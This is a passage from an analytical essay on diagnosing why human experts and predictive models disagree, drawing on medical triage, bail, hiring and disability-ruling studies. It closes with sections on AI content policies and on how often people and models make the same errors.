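A candidate W explains why an expert does better than a model if it predicts both the expert's decision and the outcome among cases with the same model score. An analyst can check this with two regressions:

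decision = a₀ + a₁·m(X) + a₂·W + error

outcome = b₀ + b₁·m(X) + b₂·W + error

Here m(X) is the model's prediction from the recorded features. Including it prevents W from seeming important only because it overlaps with information the model already uses. Otherwise grey hair, for example, would seem to be an important sign of heart disease, because it is correlated with age.

If a₂ and b₂ are both clearly different from zero and have the same sign, the expert is using useful information the model lacks. If only a₂ is clearly different from zero, the expert is reacting to something that doesn't help predict this outcome, either by mistake or because they have another aim. If only b₂ is, the expert and the model are both overlooking something useful.

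Mullainathan and Obermeyer ran these regressions on heart tracings, or ECGs, which were available to the emergency doctors in their study but not to the main model. The researchers turned cardiologists' written readings into a list of findings, then tested each finding while holding the model's predicted risk fixed. The decision was whether to test the patient for a blocked artery, and the outcome was whether the test led to treatment.

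| Finding on the ECG | Change in the chance of a test, in points | Change in the chance that a test leads to treatment, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ST elevation (a raised section after the main spike) | +7.2 | +24.7 |
| ST depression (a lowered section in the same place) | +8.0 | +19.9 |
| T-wave abnormality (an odd shape in the wave that follows) | +4.1 | −1.7, could be chance |
| Signs of a thickened heart wall | +0.8, could be chance | −8.5 |

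Both ST findings pass the test, so the doctors had good information that the model lacked. The T-wave abnormality affected only the decision, which suggests doctors overreacted to it. Signs of a thickened heart wall made a blockage less likely, but doctors didn't seem to take them into account.

The last two results are less certain because the second regression can include only the 1,261 tested patients. Doctors' reasons for testing can distort such a comparison, as they did for Schubert and colleagues' models, and here they could hide a real risk linked to the T wave. Also, cardiologists wrote the ECG readings afterwards, and the emergency doctors may have read some of the ECGs differently.

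A written reading leaves out much of what is in the ECG, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also trained a neural network on the original model's predictions and the raw signal, a ten-second recording from three points on the chest. They report that adding the ECG lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, and for every untested patient whom the original model had put in its highest-risk group.

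Giving a model a new fact can lower its risk estimates for almost everyone, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. An alarming ECG appears in 20 of them, and 10 of those 20 have a blockage. The other 80 have a normal ECG, and 4 of them have a blockage. Doctors test all 20 patients with an alarming ECG and 20 of those with a normal one, and find 11 blockages in 40 tests. A model trained on these results without the ECGs will estimate a 27.5% risk for all 100 patients, although the true average is 14%. With the ECGs, it can estimate 50% for the 20 alarming cases and 5% for the other 80.

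The average prediction falls because the doctors had used the missing fact to choose whom to test. If they had tested 40 patients at random, the first model would have learned a risk of about 14%, and adding the ECGs would have raised some predictions and lowered others without changing the average much. A large fall in the average therefore suggests that experts were already using the new variable to choose cases.

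Some of the fall may instead have come from the network's final step, which also used whether the doctor had tested the patient. That would lower the predictions for untested patients whatever their ECGs showed.

The ECGs also account for only part of the disagreement. When the researchers added them, about a quarter of the untested patients in the highest-risk group dropped out of it. Even with the ECGs included, doctors still seemed to choose patients for testing from across the whole range of risk.

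### Putting a judge's hidden cue into words

Sometimes neither the expert nor the researcher can suggest a cause for a disagreement. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a way to find one, using bail decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a model to use a defendant's charge, criminal record, age, sex and mug shot to predict whether a judge would jail them.

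The mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly a half of what the model could predict, depending on the measure. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of defendants ranked by the mug-shot prediction, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Race, skin colour, age, sex and the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained only a modest part of the mug shot's predictive power.

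To find out what else the model's predictions depended on, Ludwig and Mullainathan built a program that generates realistic faces. It altered a face step by step in whichever direction most changed the predicted chance of jail, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. This gave them pairs of faces that differed mainly in the features that affected the prediction.

People can see almost anything in a set of pictures if they look long enough, so the researchers paid online participants to interpret the pairs instead of doing it themselves. The participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail and were told whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When they then described the difference in their own words, many said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming,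 and the ratings correlated with both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions.

The researchers then produced new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and volunteers named a second feature, a wider or rounder face, which the paper calls "heavy-faced". The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not know about either pattern, so interviews with them would not have revealed it.

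A model that predicts judges' decisions can only show what influences judges. Grooming and face shape were found with such a model, which doesn't show that either is related to crime. To find out whether judges were right to respond to faces, the researchers also needed to test whether adding these features to a risk model improved its predictions of what defendants do.

The result there is less clear. Among released defendants, a 10-point rise in the chance of jail predicted from the face went with a 6.1-point rise in the chance of another arrest. The face therefore predicts rearrest to some extent, although police may also be quicker to arrest people who look a certain way. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether the link was strong enough to explain the judges' behaviour. The same 10-point rise went with a 7-point rise in actual detention. Given how strongly judges responded to risk in general,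 the chance of rearrest would have had to rise by 11.4 points to explain that. The link among jailed defendants is unknown, but it would have to be nearly five times as strong as among released defendants to make up the difference.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges were making an error. This seems plausible, but they reached it by comparing the judges' response to faces with their response to other signs of risk, and Rambachan found that some New York judges respond to risk too weakly. If the Mecklenburg judges also respond too weakly, their response to faces is less excessive than it looks. The calculation also covers the face as a whole, not grooming and face shape separately.

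In another experiment, people playing the role of a judge saw criminal records with mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered. Participants chose jail more often when the face was less well groomed or less heavy. This is good evidence that such features can influence a decision, although the participants weren't judges. According to Dell and Rambachan, the two new features and all the previously known ones together explain 27% of the variation in the predictions from the mug shots, so much of what drives those predictions is still unnamed.

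### Recording reasons, adding fields and linking records

An institution that lets experts override a model can ask them for a reason each time. The expert should record the model's recommendation, their own decision and the reason before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose doctors admit 300 patients whose bleeding scores are low enough for discharge. They admit 150 because the patients take blood thinners, and 18 of these (12%) have a bad outcome. They admit the other 150 because the patients "looked unwell", and 3 of these (2%) have a bad outcome. If the rate is also 2% among patients with the same scores who were sent home, blood thinner use is a promising candidate for the information missing from the score, and looking unwell is not.

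The hospital can't resolve this from the log, because doctors give a reason only when it changes their decision. Some patients on blood thinners went home without anyone mentioning the drug, and they may have been fine. The hospital therefore has to add a field for blood thinners and fill it in for every patient, including those on whom the doctor and the score agree. It can then run the two regressions.

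A new field is useful for prediction only if staff can fill it in before the decision. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out everything recorded after a patient reached the triage desk. Some doctors' notes carry the date of the visit even though the doctor finished them days or weeks later, when the test results were known. A model trained on such notes would look very accurate and then fail with new patients. Test results cause a similar problem, because a result exists only if a doctor was worried enough to order the test.

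Sometimes the missing fact is already in another database. Hospitals often store ECGs separately from the main patient record, which is partly why risk models seldom use them. Harris County's data left out charges from other counties, but those counties' courts presumably have them on file.

Linking datasets can also supply missing outcomes. A patient who goes home with an undetected heart attack and dies there may never appear in the hospital's records again. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found such deaths by linking the hospital's data to Social Security records. They also searched the billing codes and found many codes for heart tests that other researchers had missed. In the national Medicare data, the extra codes added 11% to the number of tests, so some patients who seem untested in other studies had probably been tested.

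### Inconsistent screeners as a source of data

A company has no data on the job performance of applicants it never interviewed. But if its screeners are inconsistent, they will sometimes interview the kind of person they usually reject, and the company will find out how such people perform. Cowgill worked out when these cases provide enough data for a model to learn from.

In Cowgill's set-up, a screener repeatedly chooses between two kinds of applicant. Suppose the stronger kind has a 60% chance of passing an interview and the weaker kind 30%. The screener is biased towards the weaker kind, but random changes of mood sometimes outweigh the bias. The company's data show only who received an offer, so an applicant who failed the interview looks the same as one who was never interviewed. A model trained on these data always picks whichever kind has received more offers.

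| How often the screener picks the stronger applicant | Offers per 100 stronger applicants | Offers per 100 weaker applicants | Interviews passed per 100, screener | Interviews passed per 100, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% of the time | 12 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 40% of the time | 24 | 18 | 42 | 60 |

If the screener is perfectly consistent, the model copies the bias exactly. With a little noise, the model is worse than the screener, because it learns the bias but not the lucky exceptions. With these numbers, the model does better only if the screener picks the stronger applicants more than a third of the time. Less noise is needed when the applicants differ more. If the weaker kind had only a 10% chance of passing, the screener would need to pick the stronger kind just over 14% of the time.

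A company can make much better use of the same noise by recording whom it interviewed. In the middle row, the company interviewed 20 of the stronger applicants, of whom 12 (60%) passed, and 80 of the weaker ones, of whom 24 (30%) passed. A model trained on the interviewed applicants would therefore choose correctly, even though the screener rarely did.

All of this depends on the noise being unrelated to the applicants' quality. If the screener interviews applicants from an unfashionable college only when a friend recommends them highly, those interviews will make the college's other applicants look better than they are. The gang tattoo example has the same problem.

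Cowgill tested a model of this kind on about 40,000 applicants for the software job. The model estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned each of these 800, with equal odds, either to a guaranteed interview or to a decision by the human screeners. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The coin was necessary because only the applicants they disagree about can show whether the screeners or the model choose better. If the screener and the model would both interview someone, the result counts equally for both. Screeners interviewed about half of the applicants in the tails group, and the guarantee raised that share by about 30 percentage points. The additional applicants were ones the model chose and the screeners would have rejected. About 37% of them passed, and Cowgill reports that they were 14% more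 likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners chose.

The screeners were therefore turning away good applicants. Cowgill attributes the gain mainly to kinds of applicant whom screeners had usually rejected but judged inconsistently, such as people from less prestigious colleges. This fits the theory, but the 2020 draft gives no figures to support it. Interviewers also decided who passed the interview, and they may share some of the screeners' prejudices. A measure other than the interviewers' opinion also favours the additional hires, who wrote more code than other new employees, though lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work.

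### Deliberate randomisation

If the company now lets the model make every decision, it loses the useful variation. It will interview only the kinds of people the model already favours, and it won't notice if other kinds improve. Cowgill points out that deliberate randomisation can replace the accidental kind and is much more efficient, because an analyst can direct it at the most informative cases.

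The analyst also knows each case's exact chance of being chosen. If a hospital tests a random tenth of the patients it would normally send home, each tested patient counts as ten in the statistics. Because those patients were picked at random, private information can't distort the result.

The cost depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients in a low-risk group have a blockage. If the true rate is about 2%, it would have to test roughly 750 of them to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. At $4,000 per stress test, the tests would cost about $3 million, not counting any catheterization. Cowgill's experiment was much cheaper. It required about 120 extra interviews, and the company set the 10% threshold partly so that its staff could handle them.

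Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomisation as taboo or unethical. The objection is much stronger in some settings than in others. In the hiring experiment, randomisation could only help applicants, because those who lost the coin toss still went through the usual process. A court that jailed people at random to improve its data would seriously wrong them. Releasing defendants at random is less obviously wrong, but a defendant might then commit the crime the judge had expected and harm someone else. A hospital can ask patients to consent to a random test, but a child-protection agency can hardly ask a family to consent to a random investigation.

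Institutions can reduce these problems by randomising only where the right decision is in real doubt, for example where two experienced people have read the file and disagree. Whichever decision is drawn then has a competent person's support. Institutions can also assign cases to experts at random, as New York's bail courts nearly do, so that every defendant gets a decision that a judge thought was right. But this provides no information about cases that every expert decides the same way.

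A hotline could send investigators to a small random sample of the calls that its screeners always reject. It would learn how often the screeners are wrong about these calls, but the visits would frighten some families and take up investigators' time that other children may have needed more. No agency should run the opposite experiment, leaving some of the most alarming calls without a visit, even though it would answer an equally important question.

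## Changing an institution's rules and practice

Once a hospital or court has a good idea of why its experts and its model disagree, it has to decide what to change. A remedy that works for one cause can be useless for another. More training, for example, won't settle an argument about how many needless admissions are worth accepting to avoid one missed bleed.

| What the comparison found | Change that fits | Change that would probably fail |
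|---|---|---|
| Noise | Structure, such as a written guideline, a checklist or a second opinion | A lesson about one kind of case |
| Systematic error | A correction for that kind of case: feedback, a second look, or letting the model decide | A general push to do more or less, such as paying doctors to test less |
| Private information | Protected discretion: the expert may depart from the model and records why, while the institution starts collecting the missing fact | Making the model's answer binding |
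| Different aims | An open decision about the aim by whoever is accountable for it | Retraining the experts |

Most institutions have several of these problems at once, so real reforms usually mix the remedies.

### Bail guidelines in Philadelphia

In the late 1970s, Joseph Glancey, the head of the Philadelphia Municipal Court, worried that disorganised bail practices were keeping some defendants in jail who should go free and freeing others who perhaps should not. A committee of judges met regularly with the researchers Goldkamp and Gottfredson in 1979 and 1980 to discuss an analysis of 4,800 bail decisions by 20 judges (*Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, 1984).

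Together they designed a grid that ranks charges along one side by how serious the judges considered them, and defendants along the other by their statistical risk of flight or another arrest. Each cell contains a suggested decision, such as release without payment or a range of bail amounts. A judge who disagrees can decide otherwise and note the reason.

The grid was meant partly to reduce noise, but it also settled which aims the judges' decisions should serve. The judges agreed that a mistake about a low-risk defendant charged with rape would be worse than a mistake about a high-risk defendant charged with running an illegal lottery, so they let the seriousness of the charge count alongside the risk. Glancey wrote that most judges had always worried about how dangerous a defendant was but had not admitted it openly.

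The court then tested the grid in an experiment from January 1981 to March 1982. According to the description Goldkamp and Gottfredson (1993) archived with their data, they randomly chose eight judges to use the guidelines and eight others to set bail as usual. Staff collected more than 100 facts about each of nearly 2,000 cases.

The judges who had the guidelines stayed within the suggested range about 75% of the time. Overall, they used release, cash bail and detention about as much as the judges without guidelines did. But they treated similar defendants more consistently, and Glancey reported that the court had kept misconduct by released defendants under control. We would expect this pattern if the guidelines had removed noise and left the court's average policy largely unchanged.

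The judges who got the guidelines were chosen at random, so the comparison is much stronger than a simple before-and-after study. But with only eight judges in each group, one unusually erratic judge could noticeably affect the result. Also, if "similar defendants" means defendants in the same cell of the grid, judges who use the grid will almost automatically look more consistent. Goldkamp and Gottfredson also compared defendants whose charges were equally serious. This is a fairer test, though not a fully independent one, because the seriousness of the charge is one axis of the grid.

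The court adopted guidelines for all its judges in the spring of 1982. The researchers also used the experiment to recommend changes to individual cells of the guidelines grid. For each cell, they compared the decisions of judges with and without guidelines, and then how the defendants had behaved. They also applied the grid to a sample of the people awaiting trial in the city's jails on 9 December 1981 and estimated how many had higher bail than the guidelines suggested. A court could apply the grid to everyone in jail to identify whose bail should be reconsidered.

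Many people doubted that voluntary guidelines could work. The criminologist Don Gottfredson, who wrote the report's preface, had a sign in his office joking that Moses would have brought down ten guidelines if voluntary compliance worked. He found the Philadelphia evidence convincing, but admitted he might be biased towards the project. Goldkamp and Vîlcică (2009) argued that the bail reforms begun in the 1960s had fallen short because reformers failed to involve judges, and presented Philadelphia's guidelines as an alternative.

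The 75% figure doesn't show whether the judges used their freedom well. If the other 25% of decisions reflected useful private information, a stricter rule would have made bail decisions worse, but if they were arbitrary, the court should have wanted fewer of them. To find out, the court could group defendants by the reason the judge noted and check what happened to each group. A hospital can do the same with its doctors' reasons for overriding a bleeding score.

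### Finding errors in disability rulings

The Philadelphia judges received guidance before they decided. The US Social Security Administration also improved its rules by recording errors in decisions its judges had already made.

When the agency turns down a disability claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and finally go to federal court. Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, explain how the Council began using data about these rulings. It is an insider's account, since Gerald Ray was a senior judge on the Council and helped build the data system.

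For years, the Council sent cases back to judges for much the same reasons, and the judges kept making the same errors. Council members knew from experience which errors were common but had no data to prove it. The agency also reviewed small random samples of rulings, but most judges never learned what the reviewers thought of their work.

Disability rulings seldom have an outcome that could prove them right or wrong, so the Council compared rulings with the agency's own policies. Its members mapped those policies as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible results. The tree shows which questions a judge must consider before reaching each result, but it leaves the answers to the judge. From March 2008, staff who reviewed a ruling entered their findings in a program that now contains more than 500 questions. They answer only the questions relevant to that ruling, and their answers show where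 the judge did not follow the tree.

The right remedy depends on how many judges make an error. A heat map can show this as a coloured grid with a row for each judge and a column for each policy, in which darker squares mean more errors. If only one square in a column is dark, that judge has probably misunderstood the policy, but if the whole column is dark, the policy itself is probably unclear. The Council used heat maps of this kind to find policies that needed rewriting.

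The Council began to write training modules for errors by individuals. By 2012 it had identified 170 types of error. A judge who keeps making one of them can receive a module that explains the rule, the common ways of misapplying it and how to avoid them. Ray and Lubbers think this works better than general training, because most people in a general class don't have the problem it covers.

When a policy was unclear, the agency asked for help from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Many of the topics came from the Council's data. For example, after the Conference studied what evidence claimants should have to submit, the agency proposed a rule in 2014 that would require them to submit all of it, with some exceptions.

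The Council also reviewed some rulings without waiting for an appeal. From 2011, it checked a random sample of about 3,700 to 7,100 rulings a year, mostly approvals. Later, its staff and data scientists wrote programs that pick out rulings likely to contain particular errors. A person reviews each of these rulings in full before the Council corrects anything. The agency now also has *INSIGHT*, a machine-learning program that analyses the text of rulings to help the people who decide claims.

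Ray and Lubbers report these results:

| Year to September | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants who appealed to the Council, as a share of those who could | 39.5% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Council decisions that sent the case back to a judge | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Cases that federal courts sent back, per 100 new court cases | 49.5 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 47.4 |

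The second row shows the clearest improvement, a fall of about a third. But the Council decides which cases to send back, so the fall could mean that judges made fewer errors or that reviewers found fewer. The Council and its staff also worked faster, handling about 146 appeals per employee in 2013, up from about 100 in 2011. Better software may explain the increase, but people who spend less time on each case may also miss more.

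The federal courts are a more independent check, and their figures are less encouraging. Ray and Lubbers describe a decline in the rate at which courts sent cases back, but by 2014 the rate had risen most of the way back. This measure is also imperfect, because many of the cases sent back in one year began in an earlier one, so a change in the number of new cases can shift the rate.

The agency's inspector general found quality problems in 66% of the rulings it identified for 2010 and 28% for 2013. But the agency had made several changes at once, including limiting how many cases it assigned to judges, which may have given them more time for each one. Without a comparison group like Philadelphia's, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from feedback.

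Judges still differ widely in how often they approve claims. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by auditors who work for Congress, estimated that a typical claimant's chance of approval could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Agency officials said this was unsurprising because appeals are complex. According to Chronicle Legal, an unofficial website that republishes the agency's data, 281 of 1,000 judges approved fewer than half of their claims in the year to July 2026, and 208 approved more than 70%. Chronicle Legal's figures don't adjust for differences between the judges' cases. A noise audit would show more directly how much of the variation comes from the judges themselves.

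### Rewriting rules for AI systems

Companies that run AI systems and online platforms also have to find out whether their written rules are clear. Content moderators, for example, decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. In August 2023 OpenAI described, in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, how a language model could help to improve such rules:

1. Experts write a policy and use it to label a small set of examples.
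2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the examples on which the labels differ, ask GPT-4 for its reasons, and clarify the policy where its wording is ambiguous.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied with the policy.

Suppose a policy bans advice on shoplifting, and a shopkeeper asks how thieves remove security tags. The experts allow the question because they have always allowed advice on preventing crime. GPT-4 has only the written policy, which doesn't mention prevention, so it labels the question a violation. The experts' private information here is about the rule, not the case, and they can give it to the model and every new moderator by adding a sentence to the policy.

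Experts and the model can disagree even when the policy is well worded. The Decoder reported that well-trained moderators did better than GPT-4 in every area OpenAI tested, though often only slightly, while less well-trained moderators did about as well as GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's mistakes must therefore have been misreadings. If the experts rewrote the policy after each misreading, it would fill up with clauses that no person needs. To tell misreadings from bad wording, the experts could give the policy to several new moderators and see whether those moderators disagree about the same examples. The experts should also test the final wording on new examples, since they have adjusted it to fit the old ones.

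OpenAI later compared the public's judgements with its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive topics, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same responses by applying the document.

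On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, most often about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret because people also disagree with each other, so no document could match them all. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document. That could have made the document look closer to public opinion than it is.

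OpenAI tried two ways of using the disagreements to reword the document. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, proposed a change, and ran the ranker again to see whether agreement improved. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as that people wanted the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's method would be slow with many more participants.

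OpenAI also separated clarifications, where people wanted what the document already intended, from changes of principle, where they wanted something else. A clarification mostly requires redrafting, but a change of principle requires deciding what the document should aim for.

The main clarification concerned politics. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI added wording that permits content for a broad audience on any political topic. This wording appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which allows the assistant to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

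LLMBase also reports two requests that OpenAI did not grant. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed for more research, and the October version still restricts it. The participants ranked responses to individual prompts, so they had no particular reason to think about what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. OpenAI had a good reason to weigh that separately, but doing so meant that the company, not the public, decided on the aim.

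Changing the document doesn't automatically change what the models do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' own published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average, and less often for the rule against political manipulation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document and teach behaviour that conflicts with it. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible, and it reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones. It also lists wording that readers can reasonably interpret in different ways among the usual reasons for revising the document.

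### Automating only some decisions

When experts keep making the same mistake despite feedback and guidelines, an institution can let a model decide those cases without automating the rest. Rambachan simulated both partial and full automation for the New York judges who had failed his test. Most of these judges' detectable mistakes involved the safest and the riskiest defendants.

The simulation scored each option by social welfare, which here combines the harm of missed court dates with the harm of detention. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so Rambachan calculated the worst score the data allowed. When the algorithm decided only the cases at the two ends of the risk scale, this worst-case score was never lower than under the judges and up to 20% higher. When the algorithm decided every case, the score could be up to 25% lower, depending on the weight given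 to each harm.

An invented example shows how a model can improve some decisions and spoil others. A judge hears 400 cases:

- Of the 50 riskiest defendants, 80% would miss court. The judge jails only half of them, more or less at random.
- Of the 50 safest, 10% would miss court. The judge jails 10 of them, also at random.
- The model gives each of the other 300 a 40% risk. The judge can see something the model can't, and divides them into 150 with a 60% risk, whom the judge jails, and 150 with a 20% risk, whom the judge releases.

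The model's rule is to jail anyone whose risk is above 50%. The table counts missed court dates and needless detentions together, as if they were equally bad.

| Defendants | Mistakes by the judge | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 riskiest | 25 | 10 |
| 300 in the middle | 90 | 120 |
| 50 safest | 13 | 5 |
| All 400 | 128 | 135 |

If the model decides only the cases at the two ends and the judge decides the rest, they make 105 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone. This corrects the judge's errors at the ends and still uses what the judge knows about the people in the middle.

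The 25% loss in Rambachan's simulation is the largest across the weights he tried, under pessimistic assumptions about people whose behaviour nobody has seen, so full automation might work much better than that. But a court that can't rule out such a loss has a good reason to start with the cases in which it has found mistakes.

The court should also test its choice of cases on new data. It could begin by having a second judge review any decision to jail one of the safest defendants or release one of the riskiest. This would be slower than automation, but a judge would still see the rare defendant whose file is misleading.

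Experts shouldn't necessarily decide the middle cases either. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. An institution should therefore protect discretion only where it has evidence that its experts know something the model doesn't. It could allow overrides for reasons that past outcomes support, such as blood thinners in the bleeding example, and ask for a colleague's agreement when the reason is a vague impression.

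### Uniform rules and individual judgement

Guidelines and automation both make decisions more uniform, which can spread a mistake to every case. Suppose 100 people have a condition that prevents them from working, but only half of the judges recognise this. About 50 of the 100 will get disability benefits. If the agency then makes every judge follow a policy that treats the condition as minor, none of the 100 will get them.

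Supporters of uniform rules can reply that the first situation was also bad and much harder to notice. The 50 people lost because of the judge they happened to get, and their cases were scattered among thousands of others. A written policy that turns down all 100 gives their lawyers one sentence to challenge, and correcting it helps everyone. This is a good reply if someone is checking the policy. But uniformity can make checking harder, because researchers often rely on differences between lenient and strict judges to test whether a rule works.

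Philadelphia's guidelines made cash bail more consistent, but they didn't settle whether a court should set cash bail at all. Yet Glancey thought consistency might eventually force the judges to face that question. He suspected they were using cash bail as a "hedge" that let them blame a defendant's lack of money for a detention they had really ordered themselves.

The law can also limit how far an institution may standardise its decisions. The Social Security Act requires the agency to discuss the evidence and give its reasons when it turns down a disability claim, and federal courts have sent back many rulings that failed to do so. A judge can't meet that requirement by reporting a score. The Appeals Council therefore standardised the questions and left the judgement to the judge, though a judge whose rulings are repeatedly sent back may start to change the answers too.

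OpenAI uses a similar compromise in its Model Spec. A few fixed rules cover serious dangers, and nobody who uses the model can override them. Most of the rest are defaults, which users can change. OpenAI argues that explicit rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and give people something definite to criticise. But it doesn't expect rules to cover everything that matters, and compares the document to a constitution that still needs rulings on individual cases.

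Experts may also decide defensively when they know someone is scoring them. If a bail judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. Without an experiment, though, nobody can directly show that a detention was needless, as Don Gottfredson points out in his preface to the Philadelphia report. A judge whose score depended on missed court dates could therefore improve it by jailing more people, including many who would have come to court.

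Disability judges face a similar temptation because claimants rarely appeal an approval, so a judge who wants fewer cases sent back could approve more claims. The Appeals Council's random reviews of approvals discourage this. But in 2015 the Council still only hoped to add random reviews of unappealed denials, so a judge could avoid random review by denying a claim, and would face scrutiny only if the claimant appealed. Ray and Lubbers report that the share of rulings denying benefits rose after 2011. Judges may have been applying the policy more accurately, or they may have become more cautious about approving claims.

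An institution can reduce defensive decisions by sampling both kinds of decision at random and using the results to teach people instead of punishing them. Social Security's regulations already forbid the Council to choose rulings for correction by the judge's name or office. It may study one judge's work to give feedback, but it normally leaves the outcomes of those cases alone. The Administrative Conference recommended going further by keeping the results of selective reviews entirely out of evaluation and discipline. That would make judges less afraid of the reviews, but the agency could then do little about a judge who ignores the feedback.

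## Errors that the comparison hides or creates

Most uses of the comparison start with the cases where the expert and the model disagree. If both make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody has a reason to review the case.

Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and gets 20 wrong, while a model gets 10 wrong. If their errors are independent, the model's 10% error rate also applies to the 20 patients the expert got wrong, so both are wrong on 2 of them. If some patients are hard for both, the overlap will be larger, say 8.

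| Per 100 patients | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the expert wrong | 18 | 12 |
| Only the model wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 14 |
| Share of the expert's errors that cause a disagreement | 90% | 60% |
| Share of disagreements in which the model is at fault | 31% | 14% |

At a hospital with overlapping errors, the comparison misses 8 of the expert's 20 mistakes. The hospital would probably still be pleased with the results it could see, because the expert and the model seldom disagree, and the model is usually right when they do. The hospital can't detect the missed mistakes from the number of disagreements, because an expert who errs on 10% of cases and a model that errs on 5% would also disagree on 14% if their errors were independent.

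When the expert's and the model's errors are independent, comparing their decisions reveals more of the expert's mistakes, but it is also riskier to assume that the expert is at fault when they disagree. A manager who sent the expert a correction after every disagreement would be wrong 31% of the time, and could be wrong much more often with a weak model. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the program, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. Five radiologists who agree are more reliable than one, so this figure overstates how often a single radiologist would be right. It is still a good reason to check who was right before correcting anyone.

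### How often people and models fail on the same cases

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that hospitals should count these four combinations of right and wrong on their own patients before adopting a language model. They know of no hospital that has published such a count for its doctors working unaided.

Different reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to independent errors. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are harder than others for any program. Some patients may similarly be hard for both a doctor and a model.

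*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models on 2,133 written cases. The models listed the correct diagnosis among their five suggestions in 46% to 66% of all cases, but in only 31% to 51% of the cases that an individual doctor had missed. They caught many of the doctors' mistakes, but clearly fewer than they would have if their errors were independent of the doctors' errors.

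Those models, which included GPT-4, are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but doctors may share more of the mistakes that remain. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of doctors on 40 cases. In 17 cases, most of the doctors in both groups were wrong. The model was wrong in only 4 cases, all among those 17. A comparison would have revealed 13 of the doctors' 17 failures and none of the model's, although four cases are too few to generalize from.

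In some tasks, the experts' errors and the model's are close to independent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. The experts misjudged 52 pitches, the models misjudged 33, and both misjudged the same 20. Independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 19. The models were still right on only 32 of the 52 pitches the experts misjudged, because they made so many errors of their own.

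People and a model can also share many errors when the correlation between their correct answers is low. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs, of the kind people submit in civil disputes, from AI-generated imitations. The correlation between people's correct answers and a model's was only 0.26 to 0.34. People caught 48.5% of the fakes from one of the best generators, and the models caught an average of 5.9%. Even if their mistakes on these images were unrelated, nearly half of these fakes would fool both a person and a model.

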